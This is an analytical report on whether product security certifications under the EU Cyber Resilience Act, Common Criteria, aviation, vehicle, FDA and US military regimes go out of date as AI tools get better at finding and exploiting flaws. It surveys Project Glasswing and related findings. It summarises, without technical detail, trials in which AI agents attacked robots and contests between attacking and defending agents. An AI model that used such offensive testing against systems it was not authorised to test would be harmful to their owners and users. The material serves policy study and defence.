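The first possibility fits poorly with the legal definition, which requires an attacker to have exploited the flaw in somebody's system. Failed attempts do not create a duty to report, however many there are. The second is more worrying, because a manufacturer cannot report an attack that nobody has noticed. However, the main research he cites on this point is about identifying who carried out an attack, which is a different problem from noticing one.

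For the fourth premise, he relies on data showing that attackers now often exploit a vulnerability on or before the day it is disclosed, though he accepts that most of this acceleration came before AI agents could do such work. So the premise may well be false, but not because of AI. An update process that was already too slow in 2023 would need fixing even if AI tools stopped improving.

He proposes continuous conformity run by AI agents as the remedy, and supports it with trials of his own company's defence product on two robots. He or his company also produced ten of the 29 works he cites. This is a reason for caution about his estimates of what AI tools can do in attack and defence. It matters less for his claims about the law, which anyone can check against its text.

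### Duties that continue after the sale

Mayoral-Vilches writes that the CRA "has no mechanism that takes the adversary's evolving capability as an input". The text does not fully support him.

During the support period, a manufacturer must update its risk assessment "as appropriate" and take account of vulnerabilities it learns about. It must also run "effective and regular tests" of the product's security. A manufacturer would struggle to call its tests effective if it didn't use tools that any attacker could buy. If the manufacturer has reason to believe the product no longer meets the requirements, it must correct the product immediately, or withdraw or recall it.

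The rule against known vulnerabilities may also apply more broadly than he says. He applies it at "placing on the market", which the act defines as the first supply of a product in the EU. But the rule's wording is "made available on the market", which the act defines as any commercial supply. Under that wording, a manufacturer arguably could not keep selling a model after learning of an exploitable flaw in it. For units that customers already own, the duty to fix vulnerabilities would apply instead.

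Under Article 57, an authority must act even against a product that complies with every requirement if it finds that the product presents a significant cybersecurity risk and also endangers people's health or safety. The measures it orders against that risk may include a recall. The definition of a significant risk includes a high likelihood of an incident, which rises when attacks become easier to carry out. A new attack tool can therefore be a legal reason to act against a product that nobody has modified.

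Some products undergo an "EU-type examination", in which an independent body examines the design and issues a certificate. That body must track changes in the "generally acknowledged state of the art" that suggest the approved product may no longer comply, decide whether those changes need investigation, and periodically audit how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. This is close to the mechanism that Mayoral-Vilches says is missing, but it doesn't cover the many products that manufacturers assess themselves.

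These duties all depend on someone noticing that attackers have improved. For a self-assessed product, that is mainly the manufacturer, which would also have to pay for a recall. If nobody notices, the certificate stays valid. Mayoral-Vilches is wrong that the act makes no provision for changes in the threat, but he has a good case that it leaves the response to people who may have reasons to delay.

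### His predictions and the first months of reporting

Mayoral-Vilches makes six predictions and names a result that would falsify each. One is that people will publicly contest the value of one-time assessment after an AI agent compromises a whole population of conforming, unmodified products. This prediction would be false if AI agents carried out documented mass exploitation and officials still treated one-time assessment as adequate throughout the first review of the CRA, which the Commission must deliver by 11 December 2030. If no such exploitation happens by then, the prediction will be neither confirmed nor refuted.

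Mayoral-Vilches also predicts that an EU body will propose a mechanism that makes attackers' growing capability an input to conformity or support. The prediction fails if every official instrument through 2028 keeps conformity a one-time judgement about the product alone. Examining bodies' duty to follow the state of the art arguably satisfies part of the prediction already. He also says that if his predictions come true only through informal stretching of the existing text, that would be evidence of the mismatch he describes, which makes his test easier to pass.

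Third, he expects critics to argue that the reporting deadlines are too slow for attacks at machine speed and to propose machine-readable or partly automated reports. This prediction fails if the deadlines remain in force through 2028 without any documented challenge to their adequacy.

Manufacturers have worked under those deadlines for almost three months. As ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Once a fix or other corrective measure is available, the manufacturer has 14 days to submit its final report. The notification goes to a national incident response team, which passes it to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available. The team may delay passing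 it on in exceptional circumstances, under conditions the Commission set out in a separate 2026 regulation.

ENISA opened its reporting platform on 11 September, the day the reporting duty began. Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the first release has no interface for automated submission, so people must enter notifications through a web form. ENISA may add an interface later. It also plans to start accepting voluntary reports later, including reports of vulnerabilities not known to have been exploited. Stanislavova notes that under Commission guidance from July, manufacturers need not report exploitation they knew about before the duty began.

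The automated reporting that Mayoral-Vilches expects people to demand therefore doesn't exist yet. But its absence from the first release is not a challenge to the deadlines, and three months is too short to test a prediction that runs to 2028. The Commission must assess the platform's effectiveness by 11 September 2028.

Faster reporting would have a limited effect on exposure time. The deadline for the final report is counted only from when a corrective measure is available. A manufacturer that needs nine months to produce and recertify a fix can therefore meet every reporting deadline while the product remains vulnerable throughout.

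### Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, is the main international scheme for certifying the security of IT products such as firewalls, routers and operating systems. The vendor writes a document listing the product's security claims, an accredited laboratory tests the product against them, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work. More than thirty countries recognise the certificates, and the US government requires certain certificates for products it buys for national security systems. An evaluation usually takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

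The resulting certificate covers only one version of the product in one configuration. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a survey of how these evaluations fail, describes the choice owners face when a vendor releases a security patch. They can install the patch and leave the certified version behind, or stay on the certified version and run software with a known vulnerability. Patel, who used to carry out evaluations at a US laboratory, finds that some users of certified products choose the first and others the second.

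The scheme has a process called assurance continuity for extending a certificate to cover minor updates. Patel considers it too slow, writing that "maintenance moves at scheme speed while patches move at exploit speed". Vendors can reduce the problem by designing patches that change the evaluated functions as little as possible and by telling owners which updates preserve the certified configuration. Patel does not give typical times for the process or the share of owners who choose each course.

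More frequent discoveries would make the choice harder. Suppose a vendor issues two patches a year, six months apart, and it takes three months to extend the certificate to each one. An owner who always waits for the extension runs software with a known vulnerability for half the year. If the vendor issues a patch every month and the extension still takes three months, that owner's software always has a known vulnerability.

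Unlike the CRA, the Common Criteria also describes the attacker that a product should withstand. In the evaluations Patel knows best, the laboratory searches public sources for known vulnerabilities and tests the product against an attacker of "basic attack potential", meaning somebody with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. An AI agent lets such a person do much more, although the definition stays the same. A product that resisted a basic attacker in 2022 may not resist one in 2026. The Common Criteria therefore supports the lapse argument better than the CRA does, because the attacker's ability is part of the test.

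Certificates had this problem long before AI agents. In 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a weakness in security chips that let attackers work out secret encryption keys. The chips held certificates at high assurance levels, for which evaluators had considered attackers far more capable than the basic kind. Patel also lists TPM-Fail and Minerva, two weaknesses described in 2020, and a certified payment terminal that researchers defeated with very cheap equipment. Patel cites Janovský and colleagues (2024), who matched publicly disclosed vulnerabilities to certified products on a large scale. Patel gives no rates from that work, and says the survey itself cannot show how common each kind of failure is.

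Such cases may arise because a new discovery undermined a sound certificate or because the evaluation was too shallow from the start. Security economists favour the second explanation, pointing out that the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. ROCA partly fits both, since the weakness was in the chips when the laboratories examined them, but it took new research to expose it. If shallow evaluation is the main problem, evaluating more often at the same depth would not solve it.

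### Applying the argument to aircraft

The CRA excludes products certified under the European Union's aviation law, products covered by EU rules on medical devices, motor vehicle safety and marine equipment, and products made exclusively for defence. Industrial controllers are not on this list, so Mayoral-Vilches's argument applies directly to many of them. It applies to aircraft only if the aviation rules have an equivalent for each step.

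A Level A finding under DO-178C is not a claim about known vulnerabilities, so a later discovery undermines it only if it shows that some of the evidence was wrong. For example, if an AI tool found that a program misbehaved on an abnormal input, engineers would have to ask whether the original robustness tests were adequate. The finding would remain valid if the flaw arose because the code correctly implemented a bad requirement.

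The separate security assessment is more likely to go out of date while the aircraft stays the same. The manufacturer may have rated an attack as unlikely because it needed scarce specialists. AI agents can make that rating wrong, as they did for the hypothetical airline's ground computer.

Aviation's rules are better suited than the CRA to flaws that nobody has exploited, because airworthiness directives and Part-IS reports do not require an attack first. But a changed risk assessment does not by itself reopen the approval of the aircraft's design.

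The pace of fixes is a bigger problem for aircraft than for ordinary IT products. The owner of a certified firewall can install a patch and give up the certificate, but an airline cannot fly with unapproved flight software. Until the new version is approved, the airline has to keep using the old one with a compensating control, or ground the aircraft if no control is good enough. Mayoral-Vilches makes a similar point about robots, whose updates often have to wait for safety recertification.

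The barriers around an aircraft make this delay tolerable for many flaws. But if attackers can reach a dangerous flaw, the airline has fewer options than the firewall's owner and may have to accept the risk for longer.

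## The case for continuous assurance

If an approval can go out of date while the product stays the same, one remedy is to keep renewing it. Supporters call this continuous assurance, but they use the term for three arrangements. An authority can approve a manufacturer's process for handling flaws and updates, approve a range of changes in advance, or make a product's approval conditional on live monitoring or repeated testing.

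Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an approved infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein. A manufacturer with an approved process must already have staff and procedures to handle the flaw, but it may still need permission to release the corrected software. If the authority has approved a range of changes that includes the correction, the manufacturer can release it after its own tests. If the approval is conditional, the flaw can put the approval at risk even before a correction exists.

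Vehicle regulators, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the US Defense Department already use versions of these arrangements.

| Regime | What the authority approves | What triggers a new review | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, vehicle cybersecurity | The manufacturer's security process, and each vehicle type | Expiry after three years at most, a relevant change, or an inadequate yearly report | The approval authority or its technical service |
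| UN Regulation 156, vehicle software updates | The manufacturer's update process, and each vehicle type | Expiry after three years at most, or an update that affects an approved system | The manufacturer assesses each update; the authority audits the process |
| FDA cybersecurity duties | A device, including a plan for handling its vulnerabilities | A change significant enough to need a new application | The FDA before sale; afterwards mainly the manufacturer, subject to inspection |
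| FDA predetermined change control plan | A device and a described set of future changes | A change outside the plan | The manufacturer, using tests the FDA has agreed |
| Defense Department continuous authorisation | A running system, with its monitoring and development methods | Monitoring that shows an unacceptable risk | A senior official responsible for the system |

### Vehicle cybersecurity

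UN Regulation 155 covers motor vehicles and trailers with at least one electronic control unit. In the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK approval authority.

*UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) requires a vehicle manufacturer to obtain two approvals. One is a certificate for its cyber security management system, the procedures and responsibilities by which it handles the risk of attack. The other is a type approval for each kind of vehicle. Before granting a type approval, the authority or its technical service (a testing body that acts for it) checks the manufacturer's documents and tests a vehicle. The tests sample the security measures and concentrate on the risks the manufacturer rated as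 high.

The management system must cover each vehicle type until the last vehicle of that type goes out of use. The manufacturer has to monitor threats continually, including threats to vehicles already on the road, and assess whether its protections are "still effective in the light of new cyber threats and vulnerabilities". At least once a year, it must report the results and confirm that the protections still work. The authority verifies the report and can require improvements.

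This vehicle regulation accounts for attackers' growing ability, which Mayoral-Vilches criticizes the Cyber Resilience Act for not doing. If a new AI tool defeats a protection, the manufacturer cannot truthfully confirm that the protection is still effective, even if nobody has changed the vehicle. However, the authority learns of the problem mainly from the manufacturer, possibly months later. The regulation also requires a response only "within a reasonable timeframe" and doesn't specify a number of days.

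The management certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority may check compliance at any time. If the certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, this counts under the regulation as a modification of every vehicle approval that relied on it, and the authority may then withdraw those approvals too. Losing them would put commercial pressure on the manufacturer, but the regulation does not require cars already sold to be taken off the road.

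Guidelines from the Italian Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport (2022) show how one country applies these rules. Assessors review the manufacturer's documents, audit the manufacturer on site, report their findings and audit again if necessary. After issuing the certificate, the authority conducts surveillance audits at least every twelve months. The Vehicle Certification Agency also interviews the people involved.

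### Vehicle software updates

UN Regulation 156 requires a separate certificate for the manufacturer's software update process. SecureWorld points out that a manufacturer can meet Regulation 155 without meeting Regulation 156, because the two require different practices.

For each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects an approved system. Under UN Regulation No. 156 (*Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), this includes checking whether the earlier test results still cover the changed vehicle. A fix to the music player might need no approval, while a change to the braking software might require new tests and an extended approval. The authority approves how the manufacturer makes this distinction and does not have to examine every update.

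This certificate also lasts at most three years, but under the 2021 text, existing vehicle approvals remain valid after it expires. A manufacturer could therefore lose approval for its update process but keep the approvals of vehicles that depend on updates.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the UN's vehicle forum has since adopted amendments that make software identification numbers mandatory for updates after a vehicle's registration. Of the 43 parties present, 42 voted in favour and none voted against. The numbers help an inspector establish which approved software a car is running, which matters more as the car becomes less like the one the authority tested.

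### Experience with the vehicle rules

The available evaluations of the vehicle rules examine how they are administered and do not measure their effect on attacks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a workshop for countries in the UN system concluded that Regulation 155 had its main impact through its risk-assessment requirements. Participants warned that the regulation would become less effective if its annex of known threats were used as a checklist. These views support the argument that a process can adapt to new attackers, but they are the judgement of officials who work with the rules.

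Approving the process and the product separately has also caused trouble. Germany reported a case in which assessment and enforcement were difficult because one authority had issued the management certificate and another the vehicle approval (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal to amend UN R155 and UN R156*, 2026). In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed that the same authority issue both (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Under the proposal, an authority would have to refuse a vehicle approval if another authority had issued the management certificate (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155 and R156*, 2026).

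Industry associations asked the UN to keep the present text. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *EV and Hydrogen Fuel-Cell Vehicle Retrofits*, they pointed out that a management system covers the whole company, while manufacturers typically use several approval authorities. This is a real difficulty, but an authority that relies on another's audit must at least be able to get the findings and act on them.

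It is also unclear how the duties work once production ends. GlobalAutoRegs lists a request for guidance on the legal basis of requirements that continue after that date, including some in Regulation 155, and on which authority they address. Old vehicles are a hard case for any continuous scheme because the manufacturer no longer sells them and has less reason to fear losing the approval.

None of this shows whether attackers succeed less often against approved vehicles. A fair comparison would be difficult because nearly all new models sold in the EU must comply, and older models differ in many other ways, such as how they connect to the internet.

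### Medical devices

The FDA imposes continuing security duties on device manufacturers and approves some changes in advance. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in March 2023, covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. An applicant must give the FDA a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after sale, and a list of the device's software components. The manufacturer must provide patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular, justified schedule, and for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.

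These duties apply to applications submitted since the law took effect, so a hospital may still rely on older devices that the duties do not cover. FDA approval is not the main obstacle to many security patches, because the agency does not usually require a new application for a change made solely to strengthen security. It may require one for a patch that also changes how a pump calculates a dose, because that could affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

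In December 2022, Congress authorised the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans, which cover changes that would otherwise need a new application. Under the agency's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make changes that follow it without submitting a new application. For instance, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain heart-monitoring software on new data, provided the software still detects at least 95% of dangerous rhythms in an agreed test.

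A manufacturer can describe a type of correction before anyone has discovered the flaw it will fix. A plan might cover replacing a communications component with a patched version that behaves identically in every agreed test. If the plan is too narrow, an urgent correction may fall outside it, and if it is too broad, the FDA is approving changes it has little basis to judge.

To judge the results of approved plans, someone would need to compare failures after changes made under them with failures after similar changes that the FDA reviewed one by one. The number of approved plans would measure only how popular they are.

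### Military systems

The US Defense Department comes closest to conditional approval. Before a military information system goes into use, a senior official must accept its security risk and sign an authorisation to operate, which has traditionally lasted up to three years. In February 2022, the department set out the conditions for a continuous authorisation to operate: the programme must monitor its security controls continuously, be able to respond to attacks in real time, and build software using an approved method that includes security checks throughout development.

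The authorisation then depends on the programme continuing to meet these conditions. A team can release new software without waiting for a full reassessment each time, and the responsible official can restrict or stop the system if the risk becomes unacceptable. In September 2025, the department announced a new general framework for managing cyber risk, which also emphasises automation and continuous monitoring.

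Faster releases under such a scheme would show that authorisation was causing less delay, but not that fewer attacks were succeeding. The department has an advantage over a civil regulator because it owns the systems, bears much of the risk and can switch them off. An authorisation to operate also does not replace a military aircraft's airworthiness approval.

Supervising one's own systems also has drawbacks, because an agency can easily fall behind on its own requirements. GAO found that only one of eight FAA ground systems had a current security assessment. Continuous monitoring would help only if somebody acted when it stopped or showed a problem.

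These arrangements can affect exposure time differently. In the earlier industrial controller example, recertification took nine months and installation five. Approving the manufacturer's process may not shorten either period. Approving changes in advance can remove the wait for the authority's decision, but the manufacturer still has to repeat the tests. Conditional approval can force operators to add a compensating control sooner, but somebody must still write and install the correction.

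### AI agents that test and defend

Mayoral-Vilches wants to go further and have an AI agent test and defend a product for as long as it is in use. The agent would repeatedly attack the product with the best current techniques, work out which flaws are now exploitable, and report them to be fixed. It would also detect and block real attacks. Conformity would become "a live subscription rather than a snapshot". People would supervise the agent, which he accepts is still necessary with current systems.

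He would add continuous monitoring or periodic revalidation to the Cyber Resilience Act's initial assessment. Authorities would also maintain a baseline of what attackers can do, and a major change in the threat would trigger reassessment of a product even if nobody had modified it. For example, an authority might publish a standard set of AI attacks each year and require products to withstand them.

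Authorities would have to decide which changes count as major. If every new AI model triggered reassessment, manufacturers might never finish one before the next began. If authorities waited for proof of widespread attacks, reassessment would come too late to prevent them.

The proposal also assumes that defenders can keep up with attackers who use the same technology. It cites 23 contests between AI agents attacking and defending computer systems. Defending agents patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the defenders also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion. The proposal describes this result as an equilibrium, but a small set of contests can fail to show a significant difference even when one side has an advantage.

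His most direct evidence comes from trials on two robots, a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Hookii lawn mower. An AI agent attacked each robot without added protection, then again with his company's defence product installed. The product combines conventional protections, such as a firewall, with an AI agent that detects and contains intrusions. The attack success rate is the share of objectives the attacking agent completed.

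| Robot | Attack success without the product | With the product | Result of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 79% | 14% | The robot kept operating |
| Lawn mower | 75% | 8% | The mower stopped safely |

The attacker never gained privileged or safety-critical control in runs with the product. These are large reductions, but he doesn't report the number of runs or a margin of error, and he describes the defender's response times as illustrative. His company would benefit from a rule requiring continuous defence by AI agents.

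The comparison does not separate the effect of the AI agent from that of the conventional protections. The firewall and other hardening measures might account for most of the reduction, which would weaken the case for requiring an agent. A fairer test, run by an independent laboratory, would compare a robot with conventional protections alone against one that also had the agent, and would use an attacker that could adapt to the defence.

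The lawn mower can stop when its defender detects an attack, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and shutting down a chemical plant can itself create hazards. The trials tested a defence product, not whether an authority could use its reports to decide if an approval should continue.

### Products that change every week

Patel asks what an evaluator certifies when the product changes every week. If an evaluation takes six months and the vendor releases weekly, the certified version is about 26 releases old by the time the certificate arrives. Customers of online services also have no fixed configuration to match against the certificate, because the vendor runs the only copy and changes it continually.

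One possible answer is to certify the process that produces the versions and examine a sample of them. Regulation 155 similarly combines an audit of the manufacturer with sample tests. But sampling can easily miss a bad version. If a manufacturer releases 52 versions a year and an evaluator examines five at random, the chance of examining any particular bad one is about 10%.

The other answer Patel considers is to certify a small, stable core and let the rest of the product change. The certificate would then be precise but cover less of the product. For safety-critical equipment, engineers would also have to show that the changing part could not disturb the core, even if an attacker controlled the changing part. Patel thinks each answer gives up part of what a certificate now means, and that neither is ready for certification schemes to use.

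Buyers and courts have a related objection. With a fixed certificate, a hospital can check whether its pump runs the approved version, and a court can compare the pump with the requirements it had to meet. A promise of "continuous defence" describes the manufacturer's activities rather than the pump's condition. If a pump injured a patient, the manufacturer could show that its monitoring was running, and the patient might struggle to show which promise the manufacturer had broken.

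Manufacturers can answer much of this objection by keeping dated records. Regulation 156 already requires them to record the purpose of each update, the systems it may affect, whether they sought approval for it, and confirmation that it passed verification. A court could use such records to establish which version was running on the day of an accident and what evidence supported it.

Patel suggests giving each device a command that reports whether it is in its certified configuration, and also considers certificates that software could read and check. Both would help buyers as well as courts if each record shows a requirement the product met, not just that an agent was active.

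### The monitoring agent as a target

An agent that can block connections or change settings in safety-critical equipment is itself an attractive target for attackers. If it runs on every device of one type, one flaw in it could expose them all at once. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that a defending agent gives attackers more places to try to get in, and leaves its security to other research.

Defenders of the idea could limit the agent to testing a copy of the product in a laboratory, or to watching a live system without being able to change it. This removes most of the danger to the equipment, but the agent could then only raise an alarm for people to respond to. The manufacturer would have to choose between a weaker defence and one that itself needs safety approval. An agent that updates itself every week would also raise Patel's question again.

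### Independent review

Continuous assurance produces far more evidence than an occasional assessment, and the manufacturer is usually best placed to collect it, so authorities could come to depend on the manufacturer's own reports and tools. If the authority and the manufacturer use the same AI agent, they are likely to miss the same flaws. Common Criteria evaluation has a similar problem, because the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory.

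Supporters can reply that present certification is not fully independent either, since manufacturers employ many of the engineers who check aircraft software for the FAA. Frequent evidence could even improve oversight by revealing problems that a manufacturer could otherwise hide for years. For this to work, the authority needs direct access to the raw results, the right to run its own tests without warning, and staff who can interpret them. Regulation 155 allows checks at any time, but an authority without enough staff can make little use of that power.

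### Costs for small manufacturers

Monitoring has large fixed costs. If it costs €500,000 a year, a company that sells 500,000 vehicles a year spends €1 per vehicle, while one that sells 500 spends €1,000. Small manufacturers might leave the market or keep selling old designs to avoid the new requirements. If a small company goes bankrupt, its monitoring stops, and hospitals or factories may be left with working equipment that no longer meets the conditions of its approval.

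Mayoral-Vilches replies that monitoring need not be expensive. He cites research in which a small AI model matched a leading model's defensive results. He is a lead author of that research, and a company could run the small model on its own computers. Cheap software would help, but a company would still need people to supervise the agent, investigate its findings and correct the product.

Regulators can also reduce the burden where the risk is low. The EU gave vehicles produced in small series two more years to comply with Regulation 155, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency. GlobalAutoRegs' *Report from the GRVA Workshop on UN R155 implementation* (2025) notes that officials have discussed the problems of vehicles that several companies build in stages. For example, one company may build a van that another converts into an ambulance.

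GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* describes a proposal to exempt added equipment from further assessment if its cyber risk is negligible and it connects only through an approved interface. This would save money with little loss of security if the risk really is negligible. But AI tools could later find vulnerabilities that change that judgement, so someone would have to review the exemptions as well as the approvals.

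## Whether AI tools find usable flaws in certified software

How urgently certification needs to change depends on how many usable flaws AI tools find in certified products. A flaw is usable if an attacker could reach and exploit it. AI tools have found thousands of vulnerabilities in ordinary software, but there is very little public evidence about certified software, and most of it is indirect.

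### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran an early large test called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and fix flaws automatically. In the August 2025 final, the systems analysed 54 million lines of code. According to Mayoral-Vilches, they found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted, plus 18 real ones that nobody had known about, at about $152 per task.

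Planted flaws let the organisers measure what the systems missed, which is impossible with real flaws because nobody has a complete list of them. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that has survived years of review, so the 18 real flaws are better evidence of the systems' practical value.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic (2026) announced a much larger effort, Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public, to search their own software for flaws. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic announced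 in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join.

Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' results, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software quietly (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). More is public about open-source software. Anthropic searches open-source projects itself, reports flaws to their maintainers, and publishes running totals (Anthropic, 2026).

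| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Many confirmed flaws have not yet been reported.

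The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but not all of these were useful. Someone else had already reported some of the flaws, and maintainers are unlikely to fix others, for instance because attackers cannot normally reach the code. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counts 442 CVEs (entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities) that the company can attribute to Anthropic. That is about 0.5% of the year's total, and VulnCheck knows of only two that attackers have exploited. It also reports that Anthropic recorded just 15 more fixes between early September and early November.

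The last number, 15, comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which marks 217 as fixed. The total on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. VulnCheck's 442 entries suggest that the ledger is incomplete, so 15 is probably far too low.

Even by the dashboard's count, 4,458 reported findings have no known patch. At the recent rate of about 110 patches a month, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with them, even if nobody reported anything new. This estimate is rough because some reports will turn out to be wrong or duplicated and Anthropic misses some patches. But maintainers are clearly struggling, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

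Anthropic also reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. If the average includes only patched flaws, it leaves out the ones that were taking longest.

Unlike a volunteer, a manufacturer of certified equipment can pay engineers to correct its own code. Anthropic reported that customers of its security tool, who were mostly correcting their own code, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Writing the correction is therefore unlikely to cause most of the delay in fixing a certified product.

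### How serious the findings are

Claude and the outside security firms gave the same severity rating to 88% of the findings they both assessed. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among findings rated by both Claude and a project's own maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely.

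Maintainers know more about how people use their software and which parts an attacker can reach. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service. According to VulnCheck, they judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be of low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

Severity ratings could be even less reliable for certified equipment. A flaw that Claude rates as critical may be harmless in a controller that accepts messages from only one trusted machine. Conversely, a crash that would be minor on an office computer could be dangerous in a program that controls a valve.

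In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was withholding the details of its findings and expecting people to trust it. Publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic instead publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. This prevents Anthropic from rewriting a finding afterwards, but it doesn't help anyone judge the finding before the details are released.

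### PHP and Java

In October 2026, researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to find two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws had gone unnoticed for more than a decade. TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks, airlines* (2026) reports that companies and government agencies took websites offline as a precaution after the disclosure.

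In October, the security startup Calif told Oracle about a series of flaws it had found in Java with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model. Oracle issued a critical update in November, and government agencies in five countries helped coordinate the fixes with Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency urged companies to update every system running Java, which 90% of Fortune 500 companies use.

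Both cases show that serious flaws can remain in a program after long use and many years of human review. They don't show that AI tools can find flaws in certified flight software, although airlines use Java. The responses in both cases relied on measures that operators of certified equipment often can't use, such as taking a website offline for a day or installing an update within hours.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

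*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes discovering vulnerabilities from exploit development (turning a known vulnerability into a working attack). Epoch AI found a large improvement in exploit development but could not establish how much discovery had improved in practice.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploit development and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. In one of the benchmarks, CyberGym, a model receives descriptions of past vulnerabilities and must crash the affected programs. Mayoral-Vilches cites an earlier study in which the best systems succeeded about 20% of the time, but Epoch AI considered the benchmark essentially solved by June 2026.

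No comparable test of discovering flaws was still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI looked at published flaws in the software of 21 organisations. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Project Glasswing. The organisations may have found more flaws because they searched much harder, and older models might have found many of them with the same budget.

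The experience of curl's maintainers supports this explanation. Several AI tools had already examined the code, and Mythos Preview found only one low-severity vulnerability. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. By contrast, the maker of wolfSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, was already spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with other AI models, and none of them found what Mythos Preview did. Two projects are too few to show which experience is typical, and newer models such as GPT-6 Cyber have appeared since Epoch AI's review.

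A manufacturer has to handle a surge in vulnerability reports whether a better model or a bigger budget caused it. The cause matters more for predicting how many reports will follow, because a surge that depends on free credits may fade when the credits run out.

The finding about exploits is clearer and may also matter more for certified equipment. Recertification is slow, so this equipment can keep running old software versions whose flaws are already public. An attacker can then turn a published flaw into a working attack without having to discover a new one. Skill at exploitation also helps defenders, who can run a working exploit on a test copy to confirm that a reported flaw is real.

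### wolfSSL, the closest case

wolfSSL provides the closest public link between an AI-found flaw and a certified product. Its cryptographic library helps devices keep messages secret and check who sent them. The company also sells versions with two kinds of certification. One has been through validation under FIPS 140-3, a US government security standard for cryptographic software. The other is a kit of evidence for DO-178C Level A, which avionics makers can use when they seek approval. According to wolfSSL, the kit is mainly for checking that an aircraft computer starts only genuine software and accepts only genuine updates.

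Anthropic's findings led to eight CVEs, and wolfSSL issued version 5.9.1 of the library in response. The most serious flaw, CVE-2026-5194, was reachable over a network and could have let an attacker impersonate a trusted party, for example by setting up a fake bank website that a user's device would accept as genuine.

The two certified products differ in what is known about them. For the security-validated version, wolfSSL's *Guidance for FIPS Customers* (2026) says that most users need only install the update, but some customers may remain exposed until they also add a check to their own applications. The guidance gives no reason for this. A plausible reason is that changing the validated part of the library would require another validation. The customer's check would then be a compensating control around unchanged certified code. This resembles the choice Patel describes for Common Criteria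 products, except that here customers can keep the certified version and still remove the exposure.

wolfSSL has not said publicly whether the flaw affected its aviation kit. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5194*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, the flaw affects only copies of the library with certain additional signature methods switched on. The kit's published list of methods does not include them, so the kit was probably unaffected. If so, its narrow scope may have protected it, since a product with fewer features has fewer places for flaws. That would not show that DO-178C's reviews and tests would have caught the flaw.

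A second AI-found flaw in the library, CVE-2026-5479, shows how hard such cases are to search for. sec-certs' *CVE-2026-5479* (2026), from a database that links vulnerabilities to security certificates, lists no Common Criteria or FIPS certificate linked to the flaw. That is weak evidence that no certified product contains it, because a manufacturer can build a library into a product without naming the library in the certificate.

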